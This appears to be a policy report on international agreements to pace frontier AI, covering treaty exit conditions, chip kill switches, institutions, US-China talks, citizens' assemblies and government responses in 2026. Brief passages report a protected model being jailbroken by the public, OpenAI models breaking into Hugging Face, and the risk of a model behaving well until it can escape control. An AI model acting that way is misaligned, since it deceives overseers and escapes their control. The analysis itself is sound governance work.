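Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with a test for when its purpose has been achieved. The treaties mainly set out how a state can leave. A test for when to relax limits on AI would therefore be largely new. Companies with money at stake would try to pass it without regard to its purpose, and opponents of AI might try to keep the limits after the danger had passed.

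### Matching the condition to the objective

The right condition for ending restrictions depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. Finke suggests conditions for most of the objectives below. The one on military power comes from Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

| Objective | Condition that fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
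| Keep AI under human control | A capable model that researchers can fully explain or prove safe | No agreed test, and many developers think proof is infeasible |
| Prevent catastrophic misuse | A capable model that gives no harmful answers under determined attack | Real attackers have more time than testers |
| Limit unemployment and social disruption | A published contingency plan from each state | A plan may not work |
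| End the race between developers | One international project for frontier AI | The project could become more powerful than its members |
| Preserve the military balance | Assurance that no state's AI will undermine another's nuclear deterrent | States might have to monitor nearly all research |

An agreement with several objectives needs several conditions for ending its restrictions. For example, a model that nobody can trick into helping a terrorist may still put millions of people out of work.

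Even a precise test can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have loosened its limits because of a defence that soon failed.

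A period without serious AI incidents would be easier to verify, but it would be weak evidence that stronger models are safe, because people would be using only models of roughly today's strength while the limits held. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents on purpose. A fixed expiry date is the simplest condition and has good precedents, such as the START treaty's 15-year term. But the limits would then end whether or not AI had become safer, and companies that expected this could prepare to race as soon as it happened.

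Finke considers accuracy the most important quality in a condition for ending the limits, ahead of preserving sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent, but does not think anyone can yet write an accurate one. The paper therefore recommends imposing the limits first and using the next five years to set up an organisation that would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. The parties would then have to agree on the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement.

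Finke's model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would put the limits first and the research second because AI advances much faster than ozone depletion did.

### Two hard cases

A condition for ending restrictions is most useful when people disagree about whether it has been met. Two such disagreements are likely. Scientists may be divided on whether anyone can control more capable AI, or one state may declare the condition met while the others object.

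| Proposal | What would end the restrictions | If scientists are divided | If only one state declares the test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | A record of success in alignment, expert consensus, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | Restrictions stay | Restrictions stay, because the United States and China must both agree |
| Plan A | Great confidence that AI is aligned, perhaps around 2040 | Governments can extend the pause | It may go ahead unless others stop it |
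| Future of Life Institute's statement | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Prohibition stays | No stated procedure |
| Finke's recommendation | Conditions that the parties accept within five years | Limits may lapse if the division prevents agreement on conditions | The new organisation decides |

The Future of Life Institute's statement would keep its prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers could control it. If 60% of specialists thought so after ten years of research and 40% did not, the prohibition would continue. This is sensible if a mistake would be irreversible. But some scientists may never be convinced, and the statement does not specify how many dissenters would be enough to keep the ban.

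A council of experts could make the disagreement easier to handle, depending on what states asked it. Finke suggests that it could estimate the chance of human extinction over a period such as 25 years, with and without the limits. Lifting the limits would make sense once the two estimates were close. However, a government might care more about unemployment than the council did, or be willing to take more risk. Narrower technical questions would leave less room for such disputes, but the answers might not be enough to show that lifting the limits was safe.

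Raising the cap gradually would also help. Scientists who could not agree on superintelligence might agree on training runs three times as large as before, and the resulting models would give them more evidence. The danger is that a model might behave well until it was capable enough to escape control.

Daniel Kokotajlo described the second hard case to 80,000 Hours. Several years into Plan A, a new American president favours faster development, and US companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. China, Russia and European countries are not convinced, but they think the companies are probably right and do not want to wreck the world economy over a small risk. The United States goes ahead and everyone else hopes for the best. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than the present course, because people would have had years to examine the evidence. He also says his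 greatest concern about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous.

If more states must agree to lift the limits, they are less likely to lift them while AI is dangerous but more likely to keep them when it is safe. Suppose each state judges correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If two states must both agree, they will wrongly lift the limits 4% of the time when AI is dangerous and wrongly keep them 36% of the time when it is safe. If ten must agree, they will almost never lift the limits wrongly, but will keep them 89% of the time when AI is safe. If any one of the ten could lift the limits alone, unnecessary limits would almost never remain, but dangerous development would resume 89% of the time. Real governments would share evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so these differences would be smaller.

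Requiring unanimity to loosen the limits is the better rule if superintelligence could kill everyone, but it could make the restrictions permanent. Scher and colleagues propose a review conference every three years, which would at least oblige the United States and China to defend the limits regularly, though either could still refuse to loosen them.

### Leaving lawfully

Scher and colleagues would let a state leave the agreement with 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year, the state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, it could still face sabotage or military strikes.

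This would protect the remaining members, but a government that foresaw how much it would lose by leaving might never join. A great power that wanted to leave might also keep its chips. Finke warns that a state is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty.

Finke recommends a notice period of four months for withdrawal, shorter than in most of the 86 international agreements in a study the paper cites. The figure is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to compete with the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

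The short notice is a serious drawback because four months would give the other parties little time to persuade a government to stay. In earlier treaties that allow withdrawal over extraordinary events, the departing state decides for itself which events qualify. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states. A government that merely wanted to win the AI race could make a similar case.

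A party might still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. But all the parties can agree to end a treaty, and an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving. Finke thinks a realistic chance that an outsider would overtake the members might qualify as such a change.

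### Sanctions and the Security Council

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, ordinary enforcement would begin with a complaint. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the governing council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. States could also appeal to the UN Security Council.

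Governments know how to use these methods and can adjust them to the seriousness of the offence. These methods also leave every state in control of its own computers, so a false accusation would not immediately shut down hospitals or banks. Sanctions could be very effective against a small country that depends on imported chips.

They would be much weaker against the countries that matter most. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and either could block a finding against itself in the draft's council. Even a country as poor as North Korea has kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions and Security Council resolutions. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but reputation would matter less to a government that expected superintelligence to make it unbeatable.

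### Keys held by several states

Jointly held keys would let one state stop another's AI development without a vote. In Plan A, each new American chip would need a regular code from China to keep working, and each new Chinese chip would need one from the United States. Either country could therefore shut down the other's new chips by withholding its codes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a narrower version, in which chips would begin a frontier training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically.

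Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and shared licences but leave both out of their draft. The draft does allow the council to disable chips remotely if inspectors can't verify their use. But the council acts by consensus, so neither China nor the United States could use this power to stop the other.

Jointly held keys are attractive mainly because a violator could not veto its own punishment. Aarne and Petrie point out that built-in limits would also work on smuggled chips that inspectors could not find. Under their proposal, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' compute. They do not expect anyone to do this regularly, but think the ability would help lagging countries persuade leading ones to slow down or share technology.

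The leaders may call that blackmail. A government that could switch off its rival's chips could demand a concession over Taiwan or an end to a tariff. Kokotajlo answers that both sides would lose their new chips, so nobody would switch off chips over a trade dispute. He expects states to use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, for lesser disagreements.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that mutual kill switches can protect a country that cheats. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation, but with mutual kill switches the country punishing a violation has to fear retaliation, so it may do nothing. The losses would be even greater if states also had to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically, which would make the threat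 more believable but remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, already worries that such vulnerable data centres would invite seizure, sabotage or destruction by mistake.

More key-holders would increase that risk. If each had a 1% chance per year of stopping the chips through error, hacking or extortion, two would have an 18% chance of at least one shutdown in ten years, and five would have a 39% chance. Requiring two states to act together would reduce the risk, but the United States and China would then each need a partner to stop the other.

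The danger also depends on what the keys control. A key to every chip is a powerful tool for blackmail because a country's economy would depend on those chips. A key to new training runs is much less threatening, since existing services would continue if a state withheld approval. But that state would lose so little by withholding approval that it could block progress indefinitely, even after nearly everyone else considered AI safe. A key to training runs is still the better choice for an agreement meant to slow development, especially if a refusal expired unless several states renewed it. Aarne and Petrie warn that this kind of key would be harder to build, because the hardware would have to recognise which training runs advance the frontier.

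### How bad a collapse would be

If enforcement failed, the chips built under Plan A would speed up the race that followed. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and ten-thousandfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a rougher figure of about a month for 2033. At the 2040 speed, a government would hardly have time to confirm a violation and act.

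China would also have a competitive reason not to use its kill switch. In Plan A's scenario, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. If both lost their new data centres, they would have to rely on chips in storage, of which China has 8% and the United States 80%. China would destroy American data centres only if it feared misaligned AI or American domination more than it feared falling far behind.

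Forethought would prefer to ban new data centres and chip factories at first and let algorithms improve slowly, because if the agreement collapsed, anyone who resumed racing would need time to build more computers. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but objects that people can switch off a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new kinds of AI to be riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, and wants spare compute for safety methods that may be inefficient.

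An agreement could also collapse because it achieved too little. Kokotajlo's group has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with the United States and China interested in a deal like Plan A. In about two, governments cut the compute for AI development without requiring open research, and safety work made little progress. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. A few games played by people who already worry about AI are weak evidence of what governments would do, but they illustrate why states should fund safety research from the first day of any halt.

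## Which institutions and legal steps could come first

Inspections, chip registers and tests for lifting restrictions need institutions to run them, and few of those institutions exist. Researchers worked out most of the designs for them in 2023. In autumn 2026, lawyers, think tanks and campaigners turned to smaller steps that governments could take sooner.

### Four kinds of institution

Two papers from 2023 shaped the discussion. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and co-authors, compared bodies that would build scientific consensus, set and monitor standards, widen access to AI, or research its safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Robert Trager and co-authors, described an organisation that would certify countries. Both papers used institutions in other fields as models, and later proposals have mostly kept the same ones.

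| Institution | Task | Usual model | Exists for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Report on progress and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Yes, at the UN |
| Standards body | Certify that a country regulates AI well enough | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | No |
| Inspectorate | Visit sites and check what states declare | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | No |
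| Joint laboratory | Research safety, or build all frontier AI | CERN, the European physics laboratory | No |

A scientific panel gives governments a common account of the evidence and leaves the decisions to them. IPCC scientists review published research, and governments approve the summary line by line, so they can't easily disown it later. But a full assessment takes five to seven years. The UN's panel on AI has been much quicker. It released a preliminary report in July 2026, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). By 21 September the panel was warning that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

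The comparison with climate science fails mainly because climate scientists can take their own measurements, whereas much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside companies. OpenAI never released the more capable of the models that broke into Hugging Face. A panel with no right to examine such models depends on what their developers disclose.

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards that countries write into their own laws, and audits how well each country oversees its airlines. It can't ground an aircraft, but large markets can keep out airlines from countries with poor oversight. Trager and co-authors propose applying the same method to AI. Member countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries specialised chips. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 similarly proposed making access to global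 markets depend on an international audit.

Aviation regulators, however, mostly write down practices that engineers already understand, and nobody has a comparable standard for a safe frontier model. Certification would also put the most pressure on the countries furthest from building anything dangerous. Exclusion is a serious threat in aviation because almost every airline wants to land in America or Europe. But the United States builds most frontier AI, designs most of the chips and is itself a huge market, so other countries would struggle to punish it.

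An inspectorate on the IAEA's model would have the opposite problem, because nuclear inspections bind the weakest parties most and an AI inspectorate would have to start with the leading powers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to inspectors, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. The inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other under START are a closer precedent, though they ran them without an international agency. An AI inspectorate might also have to lower its compute threshold several-fold every year, whereas the IAEA has for decades used the same benchmark for a possible bomb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

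A modest version of a joint laboratory would do safety research for everyone. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a radical version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites among earlier plans. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

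Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. They could publish everything because their research had little commercial or military value. Frontier AI has a great deal of both, and private companies already have the staff and chips to build it. A joint AI laboratory that published its methods would help outsiders build AI, and one that kept them secret might become more powerful than its members. Neither problem is severe for a laboratory that only studies safety, so that would be a much better place to start.

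Some proposals combine several of these bodies. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a laboratory for joint research and a way to settle disputes. An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog compares four organisational models and prefers one that governments run with help from experts and civil society. It argues that no single state can regulate AI effectively because the technology crosses borders easily. That is true of a model after release, but developers train frontier models in a fairly small number of large data centres, mostly in two countries whose governments could control them at the source. The stronger reason for a world organisation is that those two governments' decisions affect everyone else.

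### What international lawyers have to work with

Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton, who teaches law at Yale, argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (September 2026) that technology leaders' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Lawyers can pursue regulation by applying existing law or by drafting a new treaty.

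International law that predates advanced AI can still apply to it. An article in Just Security points out that the International Court of Justice has held that the ban on the use of force applies to any weapon, and courts can interpret other general rules in the same way. One of these rules forbids a state to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. The court applied it in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. If an American company's model broke into hospital computer systems abroad, the injured country could argue that the US government had known of the danger and failed to act. *Pacing the Frontier* would be useful evidence that the government knew, since it is a public warning to the government from more than a thousand employees.

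A state can make that argument only after the harm has occurred, and the court can't hear a dispute unless both states accept its jurisdiction. The UN General Assembly could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion on what states owe each other when they allow dangerous AI development. No country can veto such a request, but the opinion would not be binding. The court took about 28 months to deliver its opinion on climate change, which the Assembly requested in March 2023. At that pace, it would answer a December 2026 request in about April 2029.

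*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the framework convention, one form a new treaty could take. States first agree on broad duties and institutions, then add protocols with specific limits, so they can sign before settling difficult matters such as compute thresholds. Broad wording can also continue to apply as technology changes. For example, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 covers nerve agents that chemists discovered only later.

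The danger is that governments agree on a framework convention and then delay the binding limits. The Montreal Protocol brought binding limits into force in 1989, four years after the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was adopted, but the 1992 climate convention had no binding national targets until the Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005. Ozone negotiations were easier because few companies made the harmful chemicals and substitutes were on the way. Frontier AI also has few producers, but a country that gives it up has no substitute. A framework convention on AI should therefore include at least one limit, even a weak one, instead of leaving them all to later protocols.

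### An agenda for Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese presidents agreed in May 2026 to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, as Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records. Before the talks, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five outcomes:

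1. An emergency line for urgent warnings about AI safety.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify pacing.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish research on alignment and control.
5. A statement by both presidents about the risk of losing control of AI.

The think tank wanted the Americans to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and to let Chinese officials ask questions. This is a good idea because the United States would give up little and China would get evidence instead of another warning.

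The definition is probably the most valuable of the five outcomes. Chinese state television had already suggested separating genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The two governments disagree about where that boundary lies. Washington defends its chip export controls as a security measure, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. A narrow definition, such as one limited to models that can escape their developers' control, would let officials discuss pacing without first settling the trade dispute.

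An emergency line is easier to agree on, but it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A working group with a fixed meeting date would at least make it obvious if the talks stopped.

Publishing safety research, unlike most proposals, can help even if the other country doesn't reciprocate. The Center for American Progress points out that Chinese developers could build American safety methods into their open-weight models, which people everywhere use. But safety research can also make AI more capable. Training models on human feedback began largely as alignment work and then helped turn language models into commercial products. The two countries would have to decide which results were safe to share.

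Chinese state television also demanded that any American rules bind American companies equally. The think tank considers this condition mostly met. The US government has delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI while exempting Chinese open-weight ones, state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. This assessment is too generous, because Chinese officials can't check how strictly the secret federal framework treats American companies, and the audits are more than a year away. Publishing the framework would be an easy way to answer the demand.

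If the talks produced all five outcomes, somebody would still have to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that a leader's endorsement achieves nothing without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds. Each government could start building those agencies without waiting for the other.

### Laws that any country could pass

In September, Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, called on every country to act without waiting for Washington and Beijing. He said governments should license AI systems before development and again before release, and make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives when the harm is significant. He also said governments should halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, and bar companies from their markets if they can't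 meet basic safety requirements.

None of this needs a treaty, which is its main attraction. But the licence would require companies to "guarantee" that a system is controllable and safe. As with the strict version of red lines, a regulator who took "guarantee" literally would have to refuse nearly every licence. Requiring evidence that a model meets a stated risk limit would be more workable, though someone would still have to choose the limit.

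For most countries, market exclusion matters more than the halt because no frontier developer works on their territory. Its effect depends on how many countries act together. If obeying the rules would cost a developer 10% of its worldwide profits, the threat of losing one country that supplies 3% of those profits wouldn't make compliance worthwhile, but the threat of losing four such countries with identical rules would. A group of middle-sized states could therefore influence American companies without the US government's agreement, provided that it did not retaliate with tariffs or chip restrictions.

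Exclusion from a market has less effect on research. A company can keep a dangerous model for internal use and sell only safer ones, and a country can't easily keep out an open-weight model that its citizens can download. The rules would have to make market access conditional on inspections of how a company develops AI, including its unreleased models.

### The next Secretary-General

UN Secretary-General António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. Hickok and colleagues at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, consider the choice of his successor critical for AI governance. They think one of the successor's main tasks will be to build on the scientific panel's preliminary report and on the initiatives Guterres announced in July. The initiatives include a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, a network for sharing expertise and a scheme for environmental transparency.

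The initiatives may be worthwhile, but none of them would restrain frontier development. A Secretary-General has no power to do so either. The UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring threats to peace before the Security Council, which would be useful after another serious incident. But the United States and China can each veto the Council's resolutions and candidates for the job. They are unlikely to choose someone who will confront them over AI.

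The group has seen what patient work at the UN can achieve. While a UN advisory body was drafting its recommendations, the group proposed an international panel to monitor AI's effects on society. The advisory body reported in September 2024, and the new scientific panel released its preliminary findings 22 months later. That is fairly fast for the UN, although the panel has no power beyond reporting.

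### Two powers first, or everyone together

The proposed first steps follow two routes to an agreement. In one, the United States and China strike a deal that other countries then join, as in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's Plan A. In the other, all countries negotiate from the beginning, probably at the UN, and agree on principles before limits.

The case for starting with the United States and China is mainly practical. They have received about 82% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022, so a deal between them would cover most of it. Small groups can also move quickly. In July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to agree to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 100 countries soon joined them.

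That precedent is less encouraging than it seems. The short negotiation followed years of failed talks and the Cuban missile crisis. France and China stayed out and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Those tests did not defeat the treaty's purpose, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence would make an agreement on AI pointless.

A deal between two countries would also depend on other countries from the first day. Inspectors could not track new chips from the factory without help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which makes much of the high-bandwidth memory. These governments could reasonably ask for a say in the rules, but Scher and colleagues' draft would not give them one.

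A universal process gives small countries a say, and they are more likely to obey rules they helped to write. But the process is slow. If it took 22 months to turn a recommendation into a panel's first report, binding limits would be very unlikely to arrive before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The United States and China could also delay a universal treaty indefinitely or refuse to sign it.

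Cass-Beggs and colleagues offer a compromise in which a core group adopts the first protocol and the rules later apply to everyone. This is the most promising arrangement, as long as the core group includes the countries that supply the chips. The two leading powers would negotiate the limits on development, since nobody else can make them comply. Meanwhile, the UN would work on tasks that need wide participation but no deal between the great powers, such as scientific reports and a common system for reporting incidents. To attract later members, the first agreement could promise them a vote on any change that tightened their obligations.

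If neither the United States nor China will negotiate, the Center for American Progress wants other countries, companies and civil society to keep the discussion going until conditions improve. Middle-sized states could also adopt a shared licensing standard, which would put some pressure on developers immediately and give Washington and Beijing a tested text to adopt later.

### Who should set the pace

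Both routes leave governments to make a decision that companies have so far mostly made themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. The company describes a potential market of $30 trillion.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants ordinary people to decide. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Landemore (2023) cites an OECD count of close to 600 cases in which a random sample of citizens studied an issue in this way. With time to spare, she would hold such assemblies around the world and finish with a global one. Because time may be short, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages:

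1. AI companies ask hundreds of millions of chatbot users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into a draft within months.
2. People from many countries discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then approves, amends or replaces the draft.

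The result would be a "global constitution" for AI with the same standing as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments that ignored it would damage their reputations.

Companies can collect public opinion on a large scale. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, and in 2022 Meta held online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with almost 6,500 people from 32 countries. Neither exercise shows that a company would follow the public's advice if doing so were expensive.

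Landemore concedes that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have biases of their own. The Economist compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average respondent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, the services she names for their reach, also don't officially operate in mainland China. Unless Chinese companies ran the same consultation, the first draft would hardly reflect opinion in one of the two countries whose agreement matters most.

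The size of a sample matters less than how people are selected for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI can make deliberation more representative by including far more people, and cites a British consultation in 2023 with over 100,000 respondents. But in 1936 an American magazine, the Literary Digest, received more than two million replies to an election poll and still predicted the wrong winner, because its readers and respondents were unlike the electorate. A random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, even for a population of eight billion.

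A representative assembly of 1,000 people that matched the world's population would have about 175 members from India, a similar number from China and only about 42 from the United States. No American government is likely to let such a body decide how fast its leading industry develops. Chinese members might also not be able to disagree safely with their government.

In September, Landemore and Audrey Tang applied the idea to the pace of frontier AI. They describe the race as a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. The players need proof that the others are keeping to the plan, and a witness they all believe. Evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly independent of both companies and states.

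Independence alone would not make the assembly a reliable source, because its members could not examine a data centre or a model themselves. They would have to rely on the same inspectors as everyone else. Beijing might also be distrustful because Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more general objection. Diagnosing a technical incident takes specialised knowledge, and giving an assembly the details could spread dangerous information. Emergencies often need a faster response than deliberation allows. Setting the pace of AI involves both expert diagnosis and fast response, because someone has to judge whether a new model is dangerous and act before it does harm.

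National citizens' assemblies have been most effective when a government had promised to act on their advice. Ireland's assembly recommended wider access to abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. France's president promised to act on the proposals of the country's climate convention, but the government weakened many of them. A global assembly would have no parliament or electorate to take up its recommendations. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is also a slow model, since states adopted it in 1948 and the binding treaties based on it took effect only in 1976.

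Landemore hopes that countries that refuse to take part would lose access to joint safety research, chips and computing power. This might worry a small state, but it would hardly worry the United States, which controls much of the supply.

An assembly would be most useful for deciding how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable and what benefits would justify it. Scientists can estimate how likely a faster pace is to lead to catastrophe, but their expertise gives them no special authority to set that limit. States could ask an assembly to recommend one before they wrote the conditions for relaxing an agreement, and leave inspections and emergencies to specialists. They would not have to create the institution from scratch. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global citizens'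 assembly, with climate change as its first subject.

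## How governments and the United Nations responded

Governments could reject the proposals, speak approvingly of their aims, sign a political declaration with other governments, or take a binding step, meaning an enforceable law, treaty or order. By early December 2026 there were many examples of the first three responses, but there appeared to be no binding international limit on frontier AI.

It is harder to tell whether the proposals caused any of these responses, because other events could also have prompted them. The summer's break-ins alarmed governments directly, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. Timing alone is weak evidence that a proposal influenced a government. The evidence is stronger if the government named the proposal or used wording it was unlikely to have found elsewhere. If the government held the same position before the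 proposal appeared, the match is probably a coincidence.

### Rejection

In the essay, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together and for democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with countries such as China. President Trump dismissed a slowdown on 13 September, a day after the essay appeared. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his main reason was China. He said that the United States was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump also called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

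The argument about China is much weaker against a verified slowdown that binds both countries than against one country slowing down alone. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. His objection conflicts with the argument about bankruptcy, because the same rules are unlikely to both ruin the leading companies and protect them from competition.

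At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's. Trump was slightly less dismissive when he spoke to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (Prokerala, 2026), he said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He still opposed "any form of robust regulation".

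The proposals probably had little influence on this position. The US government had already rejected "centralized global governance" of AI in 2025, and Trump's remarks in September were aimed at Amodei and the other chief executives who supported him.

China's foreign ministry rejected Amodei's call too, calling it "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer attribute this partly to China's fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain its economic development. They think China's position may change if Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. There is some precedent at OpenAI, which suspended part of its training in the same month it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

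### Approving words

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, probably influenced five American state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California. On 3 September, five weeks after it appeared, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that coordinated initiatives "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The phrase closely matches the title of the employees' statement, and it cannot have come from Amodei's essay, which appeared nine days after the legislators' statement. The legislators do not name the employees' statement, so the connection is not certain.

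The employees had asked the government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. The state legislators instead asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, but they did not want the framework to replace laws or international agreements. The companies might need protection from antitrust law to negotiate a framework, and state legislators cannot exempt them from federal law.

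In Congress, Josh Gottheimer endorsed the employees' statement by name, which is direct evidence of influence. But his endorsement was about mandatory domestic rules and did not commit Congress to an international effort.

Campaigners' influence is also clear among British and Canadian legislators, because ControlAI lobbied them directly. More than 70 MPs and peers, about 5% of the British Parliament's more than 1,400 members, signed ControlAI's September letter for a ban on superintelligence. The British prime minister's office rejected the ban. ControlAI's wider coalition also includes Canadian lawmakers, though some coalition members may not want a treaty that goes as far as a ban.

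In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva by asking for common safety baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He did not propose slowing development then, but in September, in his farewell address to world leaders, he called for "responsible pacing".

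The Hugging Face break-in, the employees' statement and Amodei's essay all came between the two speeches, so Guterres probably took the word "pacing" from the debate they started. It is impossible to tell whether he took it from the employees or from Amodei. His use of "red lines" in July is weaker evidence of influence. The Global Call's organisers had been using that term at the UN since 2025, but Guterres applied it to human rights. He wanted people to make the final decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and did not mention AI that copies or improves itself.

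The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and frontier AI companies on 14 September, urging them to act on "unprecedented risks". Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) also quotes him calling the race for more powerful AI a step towards "greater existential risks". The letter came two days after Amodei's essay, but the summer's incidents alone could have prompted it.

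The UN's scientific panel has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity. According to Guterres, its first report in July contained three warnings:

- AI is spreading very quickly and acts with less and less human oversight.
- A few companies and countries control most of the computing power, data and talent.
- Lies made with AI can persuade people as effectively as the truth.

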